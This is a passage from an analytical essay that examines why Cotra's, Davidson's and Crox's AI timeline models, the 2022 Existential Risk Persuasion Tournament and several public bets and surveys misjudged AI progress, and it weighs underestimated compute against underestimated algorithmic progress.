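According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but more recent estimates put the growth at 10.7-fold. Apart from rounding, the higher figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in compute and 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) Cotra assumed about 1.3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which leaves 2.8-fold for compute. The shortfall can again be divided between compute and algorithms by using logarithms.

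| | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Actual ÷ expected | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 100% |

About three-quarters of the shortfall comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's cautious adjustment to the 16-month halving time caused less than a third of those three-quarters. Without the adjustment, algorithms would have improved 1.7-fold a year in the model, still far below 3.0.

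These shares depend on which of Cotra's growth rates one uses. The 2.8-fold figure fits the period up to 2025. Cotra assumed that the largest run of late 2020 cost about $20 million. If spending rises from there to $1 billion in five years while prices fall, compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. After 2025 the rate in Cotra's model drops to about 1.9-fold, which raises compute's share of the shortfall to 44 percent. Actual compute growth is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's direct measurement is four- to fivefold a year rather than 3.6-fold. At 4.5-fold, compute accounts for 37 percent of the shortfall before 2025 and 51 percent after it.

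But comparing growth rates up to 2025 overstates Cotra's error on compute, because Cotra assumed that companies had unreleased models larger than GPT-3 and so started from a higher level. Slower growth from that level still led to roughly the right amount of compute for 2025. Algorithms had become about 240 times as efficient by Alexander's figure, compared with less than 4 times in Cotra's forecast, so nearly all of the error in effective compute for 2025 came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

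Growth rates also don't show how much each mistake delayed the forecast date. We can estimate this by correcting the inputs to the rough calculation above, in which effective compute reaches 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2050.

If spending rises fast enough after 2025 for compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, it reaches 1 percent of GDP around 2031, a decade earlier than on Cotra's path. Spending is at its ceiling by 2050 on either path, so the faster rise makes an early arrival more likely but has little effect on the median date. If spending instead follows Cotra's path and algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year from 2020, effective compute reaches Cotra's 2050 level in about 2034.

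The second result assumes that algorithms improve about 5-million-fold in 14 years, but Cotra's model limited such gains. A faster rate would have reached those limits early and then stopped helping. Alexander is probably right that the most damaging error was about algorithmic progress, but a forecaster would have had to correct the limits as well as the rate to get close to present expectations.

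The spending ceiling is itself an assumption about compute, as someone who favours the compute explanation could point out, but nothing so far shows that the ceiling was too low. One percent of GDP is hundreds of billions of dollars for one training run, and by 2050 it would be more than a thousand times the cost of Grok 4.

Close attention to compute helped Cotra, but not enough to get the forecast right. Putting the inputs of the 2022 tournament's forecasters into the same model moves its median to about 2090, largely because those forecasters expected so little spending. By that measure, taking compute seriously made a difference of roughly 40 years.

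### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Alexander's case also draws on a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, that extended Cotra's work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* presents the main lessons. The model kept compute prices, spending and algorithms at its core but added feedback in which AI attracts investment and speeds up research as it takes over more tasks. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. With its original settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

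John Crox updated the model in 2025, replacing Davidson's settings with Epoch AI's trends. This raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. Alexander writes that recalculating the model "with Epoch's numbers" yields 2030. One plausible reading is that the model was fine except for its growth rates.

The new growth rates on their own moved full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a second change. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent would take about a millionfold increase in effective compute. By Crox's estimate, AI had already covered the first part of that increase, so Crox reduced the compute required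 for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. This change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average over Crox's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios was 2030.

The order of correction matters here too. The new growth rates move the forecast about five years earlier if they are applied first and about three if they are applied second, out of a total shift of about eleven. Their Shapley value is therefore about four years, a little over a third of the shift, and the lower requirement accounts for the other seven.

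Compute accounts for only part of those four years. In Davidson's original settings, algorithms improved roughly 1.25-fold a year and compute grew twofold, while Crox's figures were 3-fold and about 4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute makes up a bit less than half of the correction to the growth rates, which works out at about a sixth of the whole shift in the date.

That fraction is only as reliable as the 2.5 percent estimate. Crox described that estimate as hard to ground in evidence and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. If the figure were lower, the growth rates, and therefore compute, would account for more of the shift.

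### Objections

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that 2050 was wrong. Alexander measures Cotra's forecast against newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. Arrival by 2030 would fall within the earliest tenth of the outcomes Cotra considered in 2020, a poor result for the forecast but one it allowed for. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that people should not read the model as a precise prediction, and he valued it while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard. These points weaken any claim about how many years too late the forecast was. They matter less for its inputs, because people have since measured compute and algorithmic efficiency, and Cotra was much closer on compute than on efficiency.

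Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks the argument over growth rates misses the main point. He considers the compute required to be by far the most important input, and also the most subjective. He says that changing only this input in Cotra's model can move the median to about 2030. In the rough calculation above, effective compute in 2030 is about 10²⁹ FLOP, so a 2030 median would imply a typical requirement between Cotra's lifetime anchor and the shortest horizon, millions of times lower than the requirement that leads to a 2050 median.

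Alexander disagrees because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date by itself. This shows that the extreme anchors changed the forecast little, but not that the middle was in the right place, which is what Kokotajlo disputes. Later revisions give Kokotajlo good support, since Cotra's in 2022 and most of Crox's came from lowering the requirement. If he is right, the three-quarters share for algorithms is a share of a secondary error. That still would not support the compute explanation, because the main mistake would be about how much a given amount of compute can do, and better figures for data centres and budgets would not have corrected it.

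Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why the amount of computation in brains or evolution should reveal how much engineers would need, and he expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, as when aeroplanes went from impossible to possible within a few years. Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has mostly followed the predictable trends that Cotra relied on, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were too small a change to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Some readers of the review think they were that kind of change. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. He reached this view without a better forecast of compute.

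Some critics suspect that the inputs did not determine the answer. They think Cotra, without any intent to deceive, was drawn towards a date that respectable people would accept, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led to a more cautious figure somewhere else. The model left room for this, because the 2022 update moved the median ten years earlier without relying on a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra also wrote in that update about social pressures on such estimates, including a reluctance to change them too quickly and the influence of friends who expected AI soon.

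Alexander answers that Cotra had little freedom with the algorithmic figure, since Hernandez and Brown had written practically the only suitable study. This is fairly convincing for that figure, but much less so for the anchors and their weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgement. If the suspicion is correct, dividing the error among inputs such as algorithms and compute cannot reveal its real cause. A forecaster in that position could have had perfect compute figures and still arrived at 2050.

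## The 2022 tournament that asked about both spending and benchmarks

Cotra expected compute to grow fast but still expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Participants in a large 2022 tournament expected spending on compute to grow very little, and their forecasts were far too low for both the cost of the largest training runs and the scores of future models. The tournament is therefore the best evidence that forecasters underestimated AI because they underestimated compute.

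The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to catastrophic risk, such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

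### Forecasts of spending

In one question, forecasters estimated the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' medians were $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030. The experts' medians were $60 million and about $180 million. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculated that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, the largest experiment of 2050 would cost about $300 million, which is less than xAI spent on Grok 4 in 2025.

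OpenAI had probably spent more than the superforecasters' 2024 forecast of $35 million on training a single model before the tournament ended. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 in August 2022 cost about $50 million, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that the forecast was therefore already too low in October. The question covered unreleased models, though forecasters could not have looked up GPT-4's cost because OpenAI had not announced it yet. Even the superforecasters' high estimate for 2024 (the median of their 95th percentiles) was only $70 million. If costs rose from GPT-4's level by 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 cost nearly $400 million, about eleven times the forecast.

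The participants had thought about compute, and they had reasons for expecting so little growth. Hadshar quotes many of them from the teams' written summaries:

- **Costs seemed flat.** One team put PaLM and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, at roughly the same cost and concluded that the record had been stuck at about $10 million for years.
- **The famous trend had already broken.** Another team worked out that on OpenAI's 2018 trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. By 2023 or 2024 the same trend would have reached $200 billion, more than the biggest companies could pay.
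- **Text was running short.** After Chinchilla, several participants expected a lack of training data to hold back the size of language models. One predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. By Epoch AI's estimate it took about 35 times as much compute.
- **Companies were saving money.** Meta and Google were cutting costs, and some participants suspected that researchers had spent so much partly to show off. Others thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would make up for any growth in the models.

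These participants were right that OpenAI's trend could not continue, but many of them then expected little growth at all, because they applied a small multiplier to the current cost. The higher forecasts came from people who asked what companies could afford, as Cotra had done.

Discussion did not help much. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and moved away from the truth by lowering them, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Perhaps the experts deferred to people with better forecasting records, but the arguments above also sound quite persuasive to someone who does not know what happened next.

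Participants also forecast the price of computing power, some of them carelessly. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article, and so predicted future prices higher than those already available. The superforecasters' median for 2024 works out to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best chips was about six times as high, outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range. But that estimate is for chips running at full speed, and real training runs get much less computing per dollar. Grok 4's estimated compute and cost also work out to about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' compute error therefore came mainly from misjudging how much companies would spend, and only slightly, if at all, from misjudging how much computing a dollar would buy.

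### Forecasts of benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These included questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

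| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of these are not really mistakes, since an outcome given a 43.5 percent probability is not surprising. The four results are also not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. But the superforecasters' row of low probabilities is hard to explain as bad luck.

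### Whether the low spending forecasts caused the low benchmark forecasts

The experts expected more spending than the superforecasters and gave each of the four AI results a higher probability, as the compute explanation predicts.

But the difference in spending is much too small to account for this. Sixty million dollars buys 1.7 times as much compute as $35 million. In the Minerva tests, eight times as much compute added 6.9 points on MATH, so 1.7 times as much would add less than two. The experts probably did better because they knew more about AI, and that knowledge could have raised their spending and benchmark forecasts separately. The comparison is also rough, because the spending figure comes from experts in several fields, only a handful of whom specialised in AI.

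The changes in the forecasts during the tournament are more informative. First-round forecasts were due in about July 2022, just after Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 percent on MATH. Many superforecasters had evidently not taken that score into account, since their 95th percentile for the MATH record at the end of 2024 was 55 percent, only 4.7 points higher. By October they had raised their MATH forecasts sharply. At least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's 2021 contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

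The superforecasters raised their spending forecasts only slightly over the same months, so they could change their minds about MATH without changing them much about spending. A defender of the compute explanation can reply that forecasters would revise their forecasts after seeing a published score, regardless of what they thought drives scores, so their first-round MATH forecasts might still have been low because they expected low spending.

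The cost of Minerva counts against that reply. One of the teams had estimated that PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, cost around $10 million, and the extra training added little. The superforecasters expected companies to spend more than three times that amount by 2024. They therefore underestimated what a model well within their spending forecast could do, because Minerva reached the score they had considered close to the limit of what was possible.

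The 2021 contest supports the same conclusion. Its crowd mostly accepted the fast trend that the tournament's participants rejected, but its MATH forecasts were also too low. Both errors are hard to explain by neglect of compute, since people who expected compute to grow elevenfold a year did no better.

Correcting compute alone still changes the forecasts for 2024. At 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. In effect, the superforecasters expected the largest run at the end of 2024 to be about the size of one that OpenAI had already completed. Extending the four- to fivefold annual trend from GPT-4 gives ten to fifteen times as much compute.

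If scores scale as they did in Minerva, that much extra compute would add 8 or 9 points on MATH and 16 to 19 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Both figures are probably too high for 2024, because scores rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent. But the MMLU record was already 67.5 percent when the tournament began, so a sensible forecast could hardly have been more than 30 points too low. Knowing the true compute could have removed a large part of that error, which is consistent with what happened when GPT-4 raised the record in 2023.

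The correction explains less of the miss on MATH, where methods mattered more. By August 2023, GPT-4 had solved 84.3 percent of the problems when it could write and run code. The benchmark forecasts' rules did not allow calculators, so this result did not count, and running code makes some of the problems much easier. But the score was above the AI experts' median forecast of about 80 percent for the end of 2024, and GPT-4 took no more training compute than the superforecasters had implicitly allowed for.

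### How the superforecasters' errors differed from Cotra's

Another question in the tournament used Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measure of algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute needed to match AlexNet would halve every 1.6 years, compared with the measured 16 months (1.3 years) and Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. Over the six years from the end of 2024, the measured rate gives a 23-fold gain in efficiency, the superforecasters' rate a 13-fold gain, and Cotra's a 3- to 8-fold gain.

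Cotra expected heavy spending and slow algorithmic progress, while the superforecasters expected light spending and somewhat faster progress. The table shows both sets of forecasts as growth per year, alongside the actual rates Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast. The superforecasters' compute figure combines their forecast of spending growth with a price of compute that halves every 4.1 years.

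| | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Cotra, from 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.0 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Compute's share of the shortfall | 61% | 44% | |

Compute was the larger error for the superforecasters. Its share of the miss is still 58 percent using the slightly faster spending growth they forecast up to 2030, and 65 percent using Epoch AI's direct measurement of compute growth, about 4.5-fold a year. This supports the compute explanation better than anything in Cotra's forecast. But the remaining two-fifths is also a large error, and perfect information about data centres and budgets would not have removed it. Even a forecaster who took the higher figure in each row, Cotra's for compute and the superforecasters' for algorithms, would have expected effective compute to grow only 2.9-fold a year.

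Hadshar points out that the efficiency forecasts are only loosely comparable. The tournament's forecasts covered one narrow task and stopped at 2030, while Cotra's were for transformative AI, ran to 2100 and included the adjustment for slower progress. When Hadshar applied a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts, compute's share of their shortfall fell to 55 percent and their halving time became 2.7 years. That is inside Cotra's range, so the superforecasters and Cotra may not have disagreed about algorithms.

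Another difficulty with the question is that matching AlexNet was an old goal by 2022, and some participants gave low forecasts because they doubted that anyone would keep working on it. One team had noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the page OpenAI had set up for them. That was sensible to check, but it is better evidence of interest in a ten-year-old test than of how fast language models would improve.

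All of these shares depend on the assumption that the superforecasters' views on AI followed from their views on spending and efficiency, but a survey at the end of the tournament suggests that they mostly did not. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" model, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from how language models improve with scale, gives a 76 percent chance of such AI by 2070 when the inputs follow historical trends. With the superforecasters' inputs for spending and algorithms, the chance is 53 percent, but their median answer in the survey was 3.75 percent.

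The low inputs therefore account for about a third of the gap between the model's standard result and what the superforecasters believed (23 of 72 points). Spending growth mattered only slightly more than algorithmic progress in that calculation, so it probably accounts for a fifth of the gap or less. For the experts, who gave 16 percent in the survey and 65 percent through the model, the inputs account for 11 of 60 points.

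The survey defined transformative AI as causing a year in which world output grows by more than 15 percent, and a forecaster could easily expect the technology to arrive without expecting such fast growth. The superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human workers or change the economy just as much. Using that answer instead raises the inputs' share only to 37 percent. Nobody knows yet whether the model's 76 percent is accurate, so the share helps explain why the superforecasters disagreed with the model but doesn't measure how wrong they were. Still, most of their scepticism evidently came from something other than their spending forecasts.

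### Trends in AI and in climate technology

Individual participants did no better over the 38 resolved questions than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The medians of many forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

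Extrapolation would have helped with both spending and efficiency, since the participants who extended past growth in efficiency gave forecasts above the median, while those at or below the median assumed that growth would slow. The superforecasters seem to have expected AI trends in general to flatten. If so, the spending and benchmark errors had a common cause, and the spending errors need not have caused the benchmark errors.

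The tournament's climate forecasts count against Suleyman's suspicion that people are simply bad at imagining exponential growth. Participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper. Superforecasters predicted $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

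Forecasters who overestimated a small industry's output by a factor of 30 or 60 could imagine rapid growth, but they expected it in the wrong fields. The climate results also raise doubt about whether the experts did better on AI because they had special insight into compute. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but optimism about their own fields would also explain it.

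Superforecasters also remained cautious about AI after spending on it became widely known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts again did better but also underestimated it. By 2025 it was hard to follow AI news without hearing how much companies were spending. The superforecasters may not have used this information, but they can hardly have overlooked it as they had overlooked the cost of GPT-4.

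## Bets and forecasts by people who followed compute closely

Some forecasters followed compute far more closely than the superforecasters did, either measuring its growth or basing their expectations of AI on it. A few published odds or bet money, so it is possible to check whether knowing the compute trend was enough to forecast AI accurately.

### The 2022 bet against short timelines

In February 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* presented the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems and called its growth "astonishingly regular over time". In recent years it had doubled about every six months. Two months later, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's researchers, and Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, offered a bet in response to a recent blog post. The post had put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30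 percent, which they thought was far too high.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven events and bet at even odds that at most one would happen before 2026.

| Event | Did it happen before 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU | Unclear; GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but the condition covered each of 57 subjects |
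| A training run uses 10³⁰ FLOP or costs $1 billion at cloud prices | Probably not |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Unclear |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably at nearly human speed | No |
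| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No |

AI results on MATH and the Olympiad were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

They probably won on the condition closest to Besiroglu's research. The 10³⁰ FLOP threshold was thousands of times Grok 4's compute, so only the alternative threshold of $1 billion could realistically have been met. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would have cost that much only at a cloud price of more than $4 per chip-hour, about twice the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate of the run's cost.

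Barnett's own assessment was harsher. In a retrospective, he wrote that he and Besiroglu would easily lose the compute condition if compute kept doubling every six months for another three and a half years. Those seven doublings would multiply compute by 128. One tournament team estimated that PaLM cost $10 million, so a run with 128 times the compute would cost about $1.3 billion if computing prices stayed constant. If prices fell 30 percent a year, the default rate in the bet's rules, the same run would cost about $370 million. Barnett and Besiroglu were careless not to do this calculation beforehand, but the omission didn't lose them the bet.

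Minerva's score on MATH came less than three months after the offer. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030 because he had misjudged the benchmark, not because language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many only required putting numbers into a standard method, and he later estimated that about 80 percent were like this. He also noticed that the old record of 6.9 percent belonged to a version of GPT-2, which was much smaller than GPT-3 and so a poor guide to what existing models could do. He could have corrected both mistakes by spending an afternoon with the benchmark, but not by making better projections of future compute.

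Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines*, written later in 2022, gives the compute explanation some support. It lists his reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner than before. The fourth is that he had underestimated the returns to scaling and the possibility that companies would quickly raise their training budgets to $10–100 billion. This is a clear admission of compute neglect from someone who was betting alongside an expert on compute trends. But those budgets are far larger than the bet's $1 billion threshold, and returns to scaling concern what compute can achieve, not how much of it there will be. His first reason was that language models could reason over long sequences more easily than he had thought, which he learned partly from using ChatGPT. He also said he should perhaps have trusted his own model, which had forecast human-level language models by 2030.

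A sound forecast can still lose a bet at these odds, since even odds are worth taking at any confidence above 50 percent. In a second bet, with a 2030 deadline, Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500, so they needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose. Still, he called most of their seven predictions poor in hindsight, mainly because of how easy the tests were.

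### The odds on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, generally expects AI to progress along fairly smooth trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such trends are a much weaker guide. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on and chose whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists their odds as 8 percent for Christiano and at least 16 percent for Yudkowsky. Christiano's figure was close to the 8.6 percent experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

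Christiano had started at 4 percent and raised his estimate after reviewing ten years of Olympiad problems. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions out of six, but four are sometimes enough, and in some years several of the problems suit a machine. He still thought an AI would need luck with the problems and a serious effort from its developers. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question. He had heard that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at about 8 percent, thought that was too low, and doubled it, in keeping with his view that the future is hard to predict.

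Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Both men had thought this unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only two (16 ÷ 8), which Christiano counted as one bit of evidence. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 92 ÷ 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano also assumed that he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did to training runs costing $1 billion. So the forecaster who expected more compute gave the lower odds. His views on compute seem to have had little influence on his answer. He described the forecast as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Even with an exact figure for the training runs of 2025, he would not have known how many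 Olympiad problems the resulting models could solve.

Knowledge of the exam was more useful. In reply to Christiano, a former Olympiad silver medallist argued that existing methods could probably solve most geometry problems, which often make up two of the exam's six problems. An AI would then need to solve only the easiest combinatorics problem and one problem in algebra or number theory to have a chance of gold. This was a good reason to give higher odds, although OpenAI's system reached gold by a different method. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the system was an experimental language model that worked without tools or internet access and did not rely on a narrow method built for the task.

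Christiano was right that luck would matter. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and that AI could already solve problems that hard. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, and neither model solved it. Christiano had given only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years.

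### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Barnett, Besiroglu and Christiano are prominent examples partly because they lost public bets, while Daniel Kokotajlo is well known because his forecasts turned out well. The three losses show that a person could follow compute closely and still expect too little of AI, but they can't show how much following compute helps on average.

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says that he had been reading work such as Cotra's and extrapolated the growth in model size. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The grading took about an hour and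 relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much, but the record is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT.

Kokotajlo's compute forecast was among the best predictions. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the evaluation compares this with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2. But the evaluation found his predictions "under-optimistic on capabilities". Like Cotra, he seems to have underestimated algorithmic progress. In a comment on Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines*, he stood by a forecast that algorithms would improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, whereas Alexander puts the improvement at about 240-fold.

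Kokotajlo stood out because he thought about how each technology would be used next. He reasoned that once models could predict text well, developers would train them to hold conversations, then to write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and then to work together in what he called bureaucracies. These steps correspond fairly well to chatbots, chain-of-thought reasoning and agents. Compute growth made this sequence plausible, but a forecaster could not have predicted it from compute trends alone.

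Kokotajlo was wrong about other things. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, and he expected far more AI propaganda than there was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right" but then lists several exceptions, including an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted. That verdict deserves less weight because Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, the scenario it introduces.

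*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead overestimated how fast AI would advance that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team, estimates that quantitative measures of AI advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

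Compute, however, was mostly on pace. The largest training run may have been an exception, since the team guessed that no leading company had gone much beyond GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, and counting all 15 equally raises the average pace from about 65 to 75 percent. The team preferred the lower figure because most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you". Its compute forecasts were good, but its benchmark forecast was too high. In 2022, people with similarly good information about compute underestimated benchmark results.

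The most extreme forecast came from a reader who replied to Barnett and Besiroglu in 2022. This reader believed compute was the only limit on AI and expected all seven events in the bet to happen by 2024. Most had not happened by the end of that year.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked a sample of predictions about 2025 made since 2023 and found that most overestimated AI. But Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI in the first place, so predictions that were too fast may be overrepresented. A list of famous forecasts is therefore a poor measure of what a typical follower of compute believed.

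### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, surveyed a larger group of forecasters. Its 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. They were not typical either, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

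| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high. The OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low, but that comparison is rough because OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks during the year. Only the Cybench forecast was badly low, by 20 points. Respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks,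 81 percent of those ranges contained it, so the forecasters judged their own uncertainty far better than the crowd of 2021 had.

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's account of their reasons doesn't mention training compute. Many extrapolated from past scores on the same benchmark. Others considered whether the tasks suited reasoning models, or how much companies wanted to do well on them. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the trend because the test seemed hard, while others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. The respondents may still have had compute in mind, especially as many followed AI closely, but the reasons they gave were mostly about benchmarks and were enough for good forecasts one year ahead.

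While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. Someone who had tracked only data centres and budgets would have missed most of what the second group learned from the announcement.

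The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even threefold growth, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have raised the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion to only $19 billion. Revenue is not the same as spending on training, so this is only indirect evidence about compute. Still, the respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly close even though they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

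## Whether spending rose before or after the surprising results

AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts when companies were already spending heavily on AI, but the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 made theirs before most of that spending. A forecast that failed in June 2022 can't have failed because the forecaster overlooked money that companies spent in 2023. If surprising results attracted the spending, people failed to foresee it partly because they had failed to foresee the results.

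### The order of events

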